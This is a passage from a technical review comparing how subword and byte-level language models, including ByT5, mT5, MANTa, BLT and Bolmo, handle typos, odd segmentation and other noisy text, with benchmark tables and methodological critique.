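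Zheng and colleagues suggest that base and instruction-tuned models both recognise the words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues in the same style and produces more apparent misspellings, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the instruction is written.

Two tests with Llama-3.1-8B support part of this. When asked to repeat a word given as single characters, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so the base model's problem isn't recognition. The second test asked which of two words was misspelled: a correctly spelled word cut into characters, or a real misspelling in its canonical tokens. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This fits the explanation, but a model would score the same if it took both words to be correct or couldn't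 do the task. Repeating the test with canonical tokens for both words would help to rule out these possibilities.

If the explanation is right, garbled output is a poor measure of how well a base model reads. The output divergence that Chan and colleagues measured in GPT-2, a base model, may partly reflect the model imitating typos.

### When the tolerance appears

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, used prediction rather than question answering to test whether a model can read re-cut text. They gave OLMo-2 7B a passage in which any token could be randomly re-cut, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Without the first copy, the average negative log-likelihood was about 2.5 per token, equivalent to a probability of 8% for the correct token. With the first copy, the average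 fell to about 0.06, or 94%. The model could predict the second copy this well only if it had recognised the re-cut text as the same passage.

This ability grew during pre-training and kept growing after the model's predictions without the first copy had stopped improving. That agrees with the finding that base models can recognise split words.

Answering correctly is harder. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, OLMo-2's failure rate on retokenised prompts fell early in pre-training and again, sharply, at SFT, but its failure rate on canonical prompts fell at the same two points. Jain and colleagues conclude that tolerance of odd segmentation follows general ability rather than emerging as a separate skill. Their result therefore supports a role for SFT, but less specifically than the spelling experiments do.

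Size makes a large difference within a model family. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* gives these results for instruction-tuned models on ARC-Easy:

| Model | Canonical accuracy | Loss with single characters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.6% | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.3% | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 33.7 |
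| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 83.5% | 58.4 |

Size alone isn't enough, since Mistral 7B fell to 25.1%, the level of guessing. The timing of word recovery inside the model may matter more. In the same experiments, removing the recovered words from the hidden states lowered accuracy substantially when the removal began in the early layers but hardly at all when it began late. Preventing the characters of a word from attending to one another had a similar effect. Llama 3.2 3B eventually recovered more of the original tokens than Qwen2.5 7B (70% against 54%), yet it lost 35.8 points. It recovered most of them in the later layers, perhaps too late to use them.

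### Beyond English

The benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?* are almost all in English, which makes up a large part of most models' training data. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. These are the average relative accuracy drops:

| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
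| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's drop with random segmentation is about twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues found for the same model. The tasks differ, so language may not account for the whole increase, but English was also among the more robust languages within the study. Performance tended to drop more in languages that the tokeniser already splits into many tokens per word. Model size helped only modestly here, with the drop on a question-answering task falling from 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

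Random segmentations usually contain more tokens than canonical ones, so longer input could explain some of the damage. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated a science test with segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical ones, and they report that the loss largely persisted. Across 24 languages, the average loss was 2.8 points, in scores that appear to be Qwen3-8B's, compared with about 6.5 points for that model without the length limit. English lost 0.1 points and Hungarian 7.8. Changing the boundaries can clearly do harm with little extra length, at least in some languages, but the limit removed more than half of the average loss. Segmentations of nearly canonical length may also move fewer boundaries, so the test can't show how much of that reduction was due to length.

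### Retokenisation and typos side by side

Jain and colleagues also compared retokenisation directly with typos, mainly in OLMo-2 7B Instruct. Their retokenisation rate is the probability that each canonical token goes through the random algorithm, which may re-cut it. They used rates from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with 30 versions of each question at every rate. For the typos, a similar rate controlled how many tokens received one single-letter error, either a letter from a neighbouring key or a doubled letter.

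The benchmarks were HumanEval, the general-knowledge test MMLU, the maths problems of GSM8K, and a version of GSM8K that asks for a Python function. The score was pass@k, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from n include a correct one. If c of the n attempts are correct, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@1 is c/n, the ordinary success rate. At higher k, varied attempts also raise the score, because only one has to succeed. MMLU has only four options per question, so ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore treat MMLU as a special case.

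On HumanEval, misspelled prompts gave better results than retokenised ones at every k, and canonical prompts gave the best results. The order was usually the same on the two versions of GSM8K. So at comparable rates, moving token boundaries in intact text did more damage than changing letters. Higher retokenisation rates also caused more failures on HumanEval.

The comparison is uneven, however. If every piece is in the vocabulary, a random segmentation of "doctor" with its space has four pieces on average, whereas most subword tokenisers cut the typo "doctro" into two or three. Retokenised prompts contained more tokens than misspelled ones. In the programming tasks, the typos also appeared only in the plain-English description. Jain and colleagues mention no such limit for retokenisation, so it may have split function names and other code too.

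The comparison with canonical prompts has a different weakness, because the model answered those prompts by random sampling but gave its most likely answer to the perturbed ones. Random sampling often lowers accuracy, so the measured accuracy gap between the two may be too small.

Jain and colleagues argue that if typos affected models only by changing the segmentation, the results for typos would have been much closer to those for retokenisation. They take the gap as a sign that the changed letters matter too, but the difference in the number of tokens could also produce it.

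### How much of the harm is segmentation?

If a model tolerates odd segmentation of intact text, segmentation alone can explain less of the harm from typos. Qwen2.5 7B lost 6.6% of its score when nearly every word in the prompt could be randomly split. Typos in one word out of twenty would split far fewer words, so the splitting alone should lower this model's score very little. The argument is much weaker for OLMo-2 7B, which lost 26.9% in the same test, and weaker still for small models and for languages other than English.

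The tokeniser may still contribute to the harm by turning a small spelling mistake into the wrong pieces, even though extra boundaries do little damage to correct text. "Do" and "ctor" together spell a word that is common in training data, while "doct" and "ro" don't spell a known word. A model may be good at combining pieces into familiar words and still fail when the pieces don't form one.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for this in *From Tokens to Words*. They took words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary and either split them at random into two to five pieces or introduced a typo. After each layer, they compared the last piece's hidden state with every row of the embedding table and checked whether the original word was the closest match.

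| | Correct spelling, split | Typo |
|---|---|---|
| Matched at the best layer | over 80% | about 40% |
| Matched in at least one layer | 93.2% | 66% |

The model recovered the original word about half as often from a typo as from correctly spelled pieces. It also represents real words differently from nonwords. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by recombining the pieces of real words, and a simple classifier using the hidden state of the last piece could distinguish them from real words with 89% accuracy. Accuracy was only 61% with the second-to-last piece, where the word is still incomplete.

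These results measure word recovery, not correct answers, and a model could fail to recover the exact word but still infer its meaning from the rest of the sentence. Kaplan and colleagues also did not match the typos and the correct words for number of pieces. Even so, a difference this large is hard to explain if typos harm the model only by adding boundaries. The HumanEval prompts had many more pieces to reassemble, so the greater damage from retokenisation there doesn't necessarily contradict this finding.

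Wrong letters may do harm because they lead the tokeniser to choose misleading pieces, or because they remove information that any reader would need. Retokenisation can't separate these explanations, which requires a model that reads the misspelled word without subword tokens.

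## ByT5 and mT5: bytes compared with subwords

ByT5, which Google released in 2021, is a byte-level version of its subword model mT5. Xue and colleagues built ByT5 at the same five sizes as mT5, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, and tested both on the same noisy text. This was the first large comparison of bytes and subwords. Researchers fine-tune both models on examples of a task before testing them on it, so they can compare the effects of noise that appears in fine-tuning with those of noise that appears only in the test.

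### From mT5 to ByT5

ByT5 and mT5 each have one stack of layers that reads the input (the encoder) and another that writes the output (the decoder). Both learned to fill in gaps in the same web text, which covers over 100 languages. The table compares the Large versions, whose scores on clean text match the clean-text scores in the noise tests.

| | mT5-Large | ByT5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.23 billion | 1.23 billion |
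| Share in vocabulary tables | 42% | 0.06% |
| Encoder layers | 24 | 36 |
| Decoder layers | 24 | 12 |
| Numbers per hidden state | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| Average gap in pre-training | 3 tokens | 20 bytes |

A subword model uses only the embedding rows for the tokens in its input, so most of its vocabulary parameters go unused on any given input. Xue and colleagues moved these parameters into ByT5's layers, where every input uses them. They suspect that this is why ByT5 did better than mT5 on clean English at small sizes. The vocabulary takes up 85% of the parameters in the smallest mT5, which scored 75.6 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while the smallest ByT5 scored 80.5. At the largest size, mT5 scored 90.7 and ByT5 90.1.

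The deeper encoder makes up for the missing vocabulary. Xue and colleagues think the extra layers learn a "soft lexicon" that connects spellings with meanings.

Both models trained for a million steps on about a million units per step, which were bytes for ByT5 and subword tokens for mT5. Because bytes are shorter than tokens, ByT5 trained on about a quarter as much text. The number of bytes per mT5 token varies by language, from 2.5 in Maltese to 9.0 in Khmer.

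### Six kinds of noise

Xue and colleagues used six kinds of noise:

- **Drop:** each character has a 10% chance of deletion.
- **Add/drop/mutate:** each position has a 10% chance of an insertion, a deletion or a replacement, all equally likely.
- **Repetitions:** each character has a 20% chance of appearing one to three extra times.
- **Antspeak:** every character becomes a capital with spaces around it, so "abc" becomes "A B C".
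- **Uppercase:** every letter becomes a capital.
- **Random case:** each letter becomes a capital or a small letter at random.

The comparison used two tasks, XNLI and TyDiQA-GoldP. In XNLI, which covers 15 languages, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The models were fine-tuned for this task only on English examples. In TyDiQA-GoldP, a model answers a question about a passage. The models were fine-tuned on all nine of its languages. F1, the score for this task, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Only the passage was noisy, so a model often had to find a misspelled answer and write it correctly.

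One setting had noise in both fine-tuning and the test, and the other had it only in the test. Xue and colleagues left TyDiQA out of the second setting because a model that has learned to copy answers from a clean passage can't be expected to correct them. The table gives each model's clean score and the points it lost to noise. The figures for uppercase and random case cover only languages with capital letters.

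| | XNLI, noise in fine-tuning: mT5 | ByT5 | TyDiQA, noise in fine-tuning: mT5 | ByT5 | XNLI, noise in test only: mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 81.1 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 81.1 | 79.7 |
| Drop | 10.2 | 8.2 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 11.4 |
| Add/drop/mutate | 9.2 | 8.0 | 28.5 | 24.3 | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Repetitions | 8.5 | 4.1 | 11.0 | 3.1 | 12.3 | 5.9 |
| Antspeak | 32.0 | 8.7 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 34.4 | 24.4 |
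| Uppercase | 7.0 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| Random case | 25.7 | 1.5 | 13.9 | 1.2 | 19.2 | 5.9 |

ByT5 lost less than mT5 in every comparison, but its advantage varied greatly. It was largest for antspeak and random case, which keep every letter of the original. A byte-level model can cope with capitals by learning that 26 pairs of English letters are equivalent. A subword tokeniser will usually break "dOcToR" into fragments that have nothing in common with "doctor", and the fragments are different for every word.

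ByT5's advantage is smallest for add/drop/mutate, the noise most like ordinary typing errors. When this noise appeared only in the test, ByT5's accuracy on XNLI fell half a point less than mT5's. mT5 had started 1.4 points ahead, so it was still more accurate on the noisy text, at 69.7% to ByT5's 68.8%. When the noise was also added to the fine-tuning data, mT5 still led, by 71.9% to 71.7%.

When deletions were added only to the test data, ByT5 had a much larger advantage of 6.9 points. This is puzzling because mT5 lost 18.3 points to deletions but only 11.4 to the mixture at the same rate, while ByT5 lost about the same to both. Xue and colleagues don't explain the difference, which nearly disappeared when the noise was also added to the fine-tuning data.

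ByT5's advantage also depends on the language. With add/drop/mutate noise in fine-tuning, mT5 lost slightly less than ByT5 on XNLI in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. With deletions on TyDiQA, mT5 lost 18.1 points in Korean and ByT5 lost 22.3. Characters in these scripts take two or three bytes each, so a one-character error changes several of ByT5's input units.

These rates are per character and damage a large share of the words, so the losses are a poor guide to how the models handle a message with one or two typos. Xue and colleagues also tested the models on real informal text, using TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets. ByT5-Large scored 70.0 and mT5-Large 67.9, but ByT5-Large also did better at summarising ordinary news articles, so its lead on tweets may have nothing to do with noise.

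### What fine-tuning on noise changes

Comparing the two XNLI settings shows how much each model learned from noisy examples. Antspeak cost ByT5 24.4 points when it was new and 8.7 after fine-tuning. For mT5, the loss barely changed, from 34.4 to 32.0. With random case, fine-tuning on the noise actually made mT5 worse on average. The results for individual languages suggest why:

| Points lost to random case | English | German | Turkish | Russian |
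|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5, noise in test only | 21.0 | 21.3 | 18.9 | 16.8 |
| mT5, noise in fine-tuning | 13.2 | 30.3 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
| ByT5, noise in test only | 3.6 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| ByT5, noise in fine-tuning | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The noisy examples, all in English, helped mT5 in English but harmed it in the nine other languages with capital letters. ByT5 improved in all ten. After fine-tuning, ByT5 lost at most 1.6 points in languages with a Latin alphabet and between 2.7 and 3.7 in Russian, Bulgarian and Greek. One would expect this if ByT5 had learned which letters are equivalent, since languages such as German and Turkish share most of their letters with English. mT5 seems to have learned about English word fragments, which are of little use in other languages.

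Random typing errors follow no such rule, and ByT5 had no clear advantage in learning to handle them. Fine-tuning on add/drop/mutate noise reduced ByT5's accuracy loss on XNLI by 2.9 points and mT5's by 2.2. For deletions, mT5 recovered 8.1 points and ByT5 3.2, although mT5 had lost more to begin with.

### MANTa: learning where to cut

*MANTa* (Godey, Castagné and colleagues, 2022) compared the same two settings with a third kind of model. MANTa reads bytes but learns to group them into blocks, which take the place of tokens. A small network gives each byte a probability of starting a new block, and the running total of these probabilities gives the byte's position in the sequence of blocks. If the probabilities for the six bytes of "my cat" are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, so "my" is the first block and " cat" the second. A total of 1.5 would place a byte partly in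 each.

The model then combines the bytes into one vector per block, giving more weight to the bytes most likely to belong to that block. Because no step is all-or-nothing, training can adjust the block boundaries along with the rest of the model. The model can make at most one block for every four bytes, which keeps the blocks reasonably long. MANTa learned to cut mostly between words. It kept "vandalising" whole, while the subword tokeniser of T5, the mainly English predecessor of mT5, split it into van + d + al + ising.

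Godey and colleagues tested small versions of MANTa, ByT5 and T5 on SST-2, a task of classifying English film reviews as positive or negative. They deleted, replaced or inserted bytes at 5%, 10% or 15% of positions. When only the test data was noisy, the three models performed similarly at each noise level. When the fine-tuning data was noisy too, MANTa and ByT5 adapted at every level, while T5's accuracy fell quickly as the noise increased. They plotted the accuracies but did not tabulate them.

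The first result is consistent with Xue and colleagues, because the noise is almost the same as their add/drop/mutate noise, under which ByT5 and mT5 also lost nearly equal amounts in the test-only setting. The second result goes further than theirs. With add/drop/mutate noise in fine-tuning, mT5 lost 8.3 points on English XNLI and ByT5 lost 5.3, a clear difference but not a collapse. The T5 model had only 60 million parameters, so it may have been too small to learn the misspellings.

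To keep training time equal, Godey and colleagues stopped pre-training the ByT5 baseline after about a fifth as many sequences as MANTa received. More pre-training might have given ByT5 an advantage on unseen noise. However, it has about 300 million parameters, five times as many as T5, which could have helped it adapt. MANTa, with 57 million, is closer to T5 in size, and it also adapted.

*Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (Lee, Guo and Qiu, 2022) reports results for English with noise in both the fine-tuning and test data. Its model, Byte2Word, splits text into words and builds one vector for each word from its bytes. On MNLI, the English dataset behind XNLI, deleting 10% of characters lowered BERT's score by 12.6 points, Byte2Word's by 8.9 and that of ByT5's encoder by 5.5. ByT5 had also trained on far more web text, which probably contained more typos.

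Random capitalisation lowered Byte2Word's score by 12.0 points and BERT's by 12.9. Byte2Word lost so much because, before it reads the bytes, a rule splits text wherever a capital follows a small letter, as in "camelCase", so random capitals broke words in the wrong places. When Lee and colleagues scrambled the capitals after this step, the loss was only 0.2 points.

### Robustness to misspellings the model has never seen

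Several results, including those for CANINE and CharacterBERT with noise only in the test data, show that byte-level and character-level models can have an advantage over subword models on new kinds of misspelling. This suggests that bytes do more than make noise easier to learn. Training on misspellings helped both CharacterBERT and BERT, and CharacterBERT still performed better.

*Bi-Phone* (Gupta, Sai and colleagues, 2023) tested mT5 and ByT5 on misspellings that a Hindi or Bengali speaker might make when writing English by ear, such as "lafter" for "laughter". The team found likely confusions between sounds by converting English words into the script of another language and back, then comparing the pronunciations. They used these confusions to misspell about 30% of the words in selected parts of SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and members of the team checked that every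 misspelling was plausible. They fine-tuned the base-size models on clean text only.

| Task | mT5, clean | mT5, misspelled | ByT5, clean | ByT5, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 78.1 | 68.8 | 79.2 | 74.0 |
| CB | 92.9 | 80.4 | 91.1 | 80.4 |
| COPA | 61.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| MultiRC (F1) | 73.0 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| ReCoRD (F1) | 68.3 | 59.5 | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| RTE | 74.4 | 67.9 | 81.2 | 70.4 |
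| WiC | 68.0 | 63.6 | 70.9 | 66.5 |

mT5 lost an average of 7.2 points across the seven tasks, and ByT5 lost 4.7. The results on individual tasks are erratic. ByT5 lost more than mT5 on RTE, and its MultiRC score rose when the questions were misspelled, which suggests that differences of two or three points on a single task mean little.

Gupta and colleagues then gave both models extra pre-training, a fifth of which consisted of predicting the pronunciation of correctly spelled words. This raised ByT5's average on the misspelled tasks from 70.0 to 73.8, while mT5's fell from 66.5 to 65.5. They suggest that misspelled text contains many tokens that are rare in clean text, so mT5's vectors for them are poor. ByT5's input is drawn from the same set of bytes in both kinds of text. They report no model that received the extra pre-training without the pronunciation task, so part of ByT5's gain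 could come from more pre-training alone.

Bytes therefore seem to provide some robustness to unseen noise, but the amount depends on the noise and the task, and can be close to zero for random letter errors. Their advantage in learning from noise is clearest when the noise follows a pattern. Results on transliteration, a spelling task with regular patterns, are consistent with this. When converting words from Latin letters into South Asian scripts, the smallest ByT5 got 9.8% of characters wrong, while the largest mT5 got 16.6% wrong.

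### Depth, text and sequence length

ByT5 and mT5 differ in more than their input units, so the noise tests don't show that bytes cause the whole gap. Xue and colleagues examined the effect of depth by training extra versions of both models. The narrower versions of ByT5 have hidden states the same size as mT5-Large's.

| Model | Encoder / decoder layers | XNLI, clean | TyDiQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
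| ByT5-Large | 36 / 12 | 79.7 | 87.7 |
| Narrower ByT5 | 36 / 12 | 78.3 | 87.8 |
| Narrower ByT5 | 24 / 24 | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| mT5-Large | 24 / 24 | 81.1 | 85.3 |
| mT5 with deeper encoder | 36 / 12 | 81.5 | 87.1 |

The deeper encoder is essential to ByT5, but giving mT5 one also helps, and reduces ByT5's lead on clean TyDiQA from 2.4 points to 0.6. Xue and colleagues report noise results only for the ordinary mT5, so some of ByT5's robustness may come from its encoder rather than its use of bytes.

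mT5 was trained on four times as much text as ByT5, and so on more misspellings, which probably helped it. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) found mT5 fairly robust for a subword model, with an average loss of 2.27% on real typos, compared with 3.67% for Falcon and 4.27% for BLOOM. The study gives mT5's larger amount of training data as the most likely reason. If that is right, ByT5's advantage over mT5 might have been larger had both been trained on the same amount of text.

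ByT5's sequences are about four times as long as mT5's for the same passage, so it runs its layers about four times as often and does more computation per word. But ByT5 was pre-trained on sequences of 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 English words, while mT5's sequences of 1,024 tokens held about four times as much context for guessing a damaged word. Altıntaş and colleagues later removed many such differences by training models that differ only in their tokeniser, including one that uses ByT5's.

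### Training and inference time

On the same hardware, pre-training ByT5 took about 33% longer than pre-training mT5 for the same number of sequences. Each ByT5 sequence held a quarter as much text, so training on the same amount of text would have taken more than five times as long. To reach its best score, ByT5-Large needed 1.2 times as many fine-tuning steps as mT5 on XNLI and 2.6 times as many on TyDiQA, but 2.5 times fewer on transliteration.

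ByT5 is slower to run than mT5, especially when the output is long. XNLI needs only one output symbol, and ByT5-Large took 12.3 seconds to classify 512 examples, compared with 9.1 for mT5-Large. Summarising 512 news articles took ByT5-Large 53.3 seconds and mT5-Large 8.6, because ByT5 runs its decoder once for every byte of output. At the largest model size, summarisation took 153.5 seconds with ByT5 and 21.8 with mT5.

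MANTa greatly reduces training time by shortening the sequence before it reaches the main layers, as later models with byte patches also do. One training step took 2.61 seconds for MANTa, 9.06 for a T5 of similar size that reads bytes directly and 1.13 for ordinary T5. MANTa's decoder still writes one byte at a time, so Godey and colleagues list slow text generation among its limitations.

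## Byte input in large generative models

Most newer byte-level models merge neighbouring bytes into patches, much as MANTa merges them into blocks, while a few process every byte separately, as ByT5 does. Both approaches now work in models with 7 billion parameters or more.

Developers of these models usually test character manipulation, such as following the instruction "swap h and a in 'that'". Robustness to noise is a separate ability to do an ordinary task when some letters are wrong. Similarly, a person who can't spell "rhythm" may still recognise it with a letter missing.

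CUTE, a benchmark of 14 tasks, is the usual test of character manipulation. Models spell words, join spelled-out words together, check whether a word contains a letter, and insert, delete, substitute or swap letters. In some tasks they do the same with whole words in a sentence, and in two they choose which of two words is closer to a third in spelling or meaning.

### Patches that depend on entropy

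Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe BLT, a byte-level model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. A separate model, with only 100 million parameters, decides where its patches begin. This small model goes through the text and gives a probability for each of the 256 possible next bytes. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain it is about byte xᵢ:

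H(xᵢ) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here, p(v) is the probability that xᵢ has the value v, given all the bytes before it. If the text so far ends in "doct", and the small model gives "o" a probability of 99% and "r" 1%, the entropy is about 0.06, using natural logarithms. If eight bytes were equally likely, the entropy would be log 8, or about 2.08.

The simplest rule starts a new patch wherever the entropy is above a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the entropy is above the threshold at both "G" and the first "e", so "G" is a patch by itself and the next patch runs from "e" to the end of the name. The 8-billion-parameter BLT instead starts a patch wherever the entropy rises sharply from one byte to the next. It also restarts the entropy calculation at each new line, because repetitive text otherwise becomes so predictable that the patches grow too long.

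A higher threshold gives longer patches, so the model needs less compute to run. Pagnoni and colleagues chose a threshold that gave about 4.5 bytes per patch in training, close to the 4.4 bytes of an average Llama 3 token.

The text then passes through three parts:

1. The local encoder, which has very few layers, gives each byte a vector and adds vectors for the groups of three to eight bytes that end there. Its layers mix in information from up to 512 earlier bytes. Each patch then collects information from its own bytes through cross-attention, a weighted average with learned weights.
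2. The global model does most of the computation. It runs once per patch and turns the patch vectors into predictions about what comes next.
3. The local decoder converts these predictions into bytes, one at a time. It uses cross-attention in the other direction, so that each byte position collects information from the patches.

### What a typo does to the patches

The entropy at a byte depends only on the bytes before it, so a wrong letter can't move an earlier boundary or create one at its own position. In "doctro", the small model assigns a high probability to "o" after "doct", so the entropy is low and no patch starts at the "r". After "doctr", the next byte is much harder to predict, so the entropy jumps and a new patch probably starts at the final "o". The next word should still start its own patch, because the first letter of a word is usually hard to predict.

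This follows from the rule, not from a measurement. If it holds in general, BLT will split noisy text into more and shorter patches than clean text, and spend more computation on it.

A moved boundary should also do less harm than in a subword model, because a patch doesn't have to match a vocabulary entry. The encoder can build a vector for "doctr" from its bytes. However, the vectors for groups of bytes bring back part of the problem. Replacing one letter changes three groups of three bytes, four groups of four, and so on up to eight groups of eight, or 33 of the 48 groups that end at that letter or at one of the next seven bytes. Many of the new groups will be as rare in training text as the token pair "doct" and "ro".

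### BLT on noisy text

Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT on a noisy version of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses which of four endings best continues a short description. They used five of the six kinds of noise from the ByT5 experiments, at similar rates, leaving out the mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. They added each kind to the description alone, to the endings alone and to both, and averaged the three scores.

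One baseline was a subword model the same size as BLT, with Llama 3's design and tokeniser, trained on the same data. The other was Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 16 times as much text.

| Noise | Llama 3 design, same data | Llama 3.1 | BLT | BLT's lead, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 1.5 |
| Antspeak | 45.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 | 12.3 |
| Drop (10% of characters) | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 4.4 |
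| Random case | 55.3 | 65.0 | 65.7 | 10.4 |
| Repetitions | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 | 9.6 |
| Uppercase | 72.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 4.4 |
| Average with noise | 56.9 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 8.2 |

The published average for BLT is 64.3, but its five scores average 65.1, which fits the 8-point lead that Pagnoni and colleagues report.

This result is about robustness, and the baseline is good because both models trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. BLT's relative accuracy drop was 0.19 on average, compared with 0.28 for the subword model. As with ByT5, the advantage is largest for noise that keeps every letter. Deletions, the only noise in the test that removes information, lowered BLT's accuracy by 22.4 points and the subword model's by 25.3. The test includes no swaps or wrong letters, so it provides little evidence about ordinary typing errors.

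Llama 3.1 did almost as well as BLT on average and better on antspeak. More training text may therefore improve robustness about as much as switching to bytes, although the two Llama models' training data differ in content as well as amount. BLT still matched Llama 3.1 with only a sixteenth of the text.

Two details of the test may have affected the size of the lead. The models choose an ending by calculating how probable each one is, so when the endings are noisy, the score measures both how well a model reads noisy text and how well it predicts it. Pagnoni and colleagues also lowered BLT's entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 after training because this improved its scores. The lower threshold makes patches shorter, so BLT probably used more computation than the subword model during the test.

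### BLT on CUTE

On CUTE, BLT scored 54.1%, the subword model trained on the same data scored 27.5%, and Llama 3.1 scored 20.0%. Llama 3.1 was worse than the other subword model at manipulating characters but better under all five kinds of noise, which is good evidence that a model can be more robust to noise without being better at manipulating characters.

BLT's scores also varied by task. It spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time, but it was hardly better than the subword model at deleting letters (35.9% against 34.6%) or inserting them (7.6% against 7.5%). It was worse at deleting whole words (56.1% against 75.5%).

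The size of the lead is less reliable on CUTE than on noisy HellaSwag. Both subword models scored exactly zero at checking whether a word contains a letter, which suggests that they didn't answer in the expected form. Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts might help these models. Zheng and colleagues measured 68.0% for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, more than three times the score here.

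### Bolmo: converting a subword model

Training a large byte-level model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Pagnoni and colleagues also built a version of BLT around the layers of Llama 3.1. After further training on 220 billion tokens, this version scored 63.7% on MMLU. A BLT trained from scratch on the same number of tokens scored 25.2%, and Llama 3.1 scored 66.3%.

Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a two-stage method in *Bolmo*. They converted Olmo 3 7B, a subword model from the Allen Institute for AI, into the byte-level Bolmo 7B. Like BLT, Bolmo has a local encoder, a global model and a local decoder, and its global model consists of Olmo 3's layers.

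In the first stage, these layers stay fixed while the new parts learn to imitate the original model:

- A boundary predictor learns to end patches where Olmo 3's tokeniser ends tokens.
- The encoder learns to produce patch vectors that have the same effect as the original token vectors after four layers of the global model.
- The decoder learns to give each patch the probability that Olmo 3 gave the corresponding token.

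The first stage uses 9.8 billion tokens. In the second stage, the whole model trains on 39.3 billion tokens so that the global model can learn to use byte information. Minixhofer and colleagues estimate that this training takes less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget.

The boundary predictor also uses the next byte, because a tokeniser's boundaries depend partly on later letters. The predictor can therefore end a patch after "flower" in "flowerbed" but continue the patch in "flowers". It soon matched the tokeniser at more than 99% of positions.

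This accuracy may be a disadvantage on noisy text. If the predictor also imitates the tokeniser on misspelled words, a typo will break up a word much as it does in a subword model. Bolmo also keeps Olmo 3's table of token vectors and adds to each byte the vector of the longest token that ends there. A typo can therefore change both the boundaries and which token vectors are used, again as in a subword model, although Bolmo's encoder also receives the bytes.

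Minixhofer and colleagues trained Olmo 3 itself on 39.3 billion tokens of the same data to separate the effect of the conversion from that of the extra training. The table gives the average score for each group of benchmarks, as well as the scores for CUTE and its multilingual version, EXECUTE.

| | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, extra training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
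| Programming | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Maths | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Other question answering | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

Bolmo's CUTE score is 21.7 points above Olmo 3's, but the subword model also gained 16.0 of those points after extra training, so the conversion to bytes accounts for at most 5.7. The training data included 75 million tokens of exercises like those in CUTE, but with different words. Minixhofer and colleagues report that without these exercises, their byte-level models did not learn the skills CUTE tests in such a short training run. Most of the loss in maths also comes from the extra training rather than the conversion.

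The benchmarks in Bolmo's evaluation don't add noise to the text, and its CUTE score measures only character manipulation. Evidence about its robustness to noise therefore has to come from independent tests, which also cover BLT-1B.

Minixhofer and colleagues also ran CUTE on other byte-level models. EvaByte, a 6.5-billion-parameter model without patches, scored 50.8%, and BLT-7B scored 52.3%, both below the unmodified Olmo 3. Two versions of H-Net, which learns its own patch boundaries during training, scored 17.4% and 24.2%, while OLMo 2 1B, a subword model of similar size to them, scored 27.5%. Olmo 3 probably had more training text than the other 7-billion-parameter models, so this isn't a fair test of bytes against subwords. The results do show that a model can read bytes and still be poor at editing them. The scores don't measure how well H-Net or EvaByte copes with noise.

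### A 27-billion-parameter model without patches

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted a much larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, to byte input without patches or a local encoder. Qwen's tokeniser builds its tokens from 256 single-byte symbols, so the embedding table already had a row for every byte. They deleted every row except these and the ones for special symbols, which reduced the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, of which 93 are unused placeholders. This cut the language model from 26.9 to 24.4 billion parameters and left its 64 layers unchanged.

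The model could barely read in this form, because the original almost never received ordinary words as single bytes. Zhang and colleagues trained it in two stages:

1. It learned how bytes form characters and words, from dictionary entries and conversations written by the original Qwen.
2. It read Wikipedia, mixed with more of the same material.

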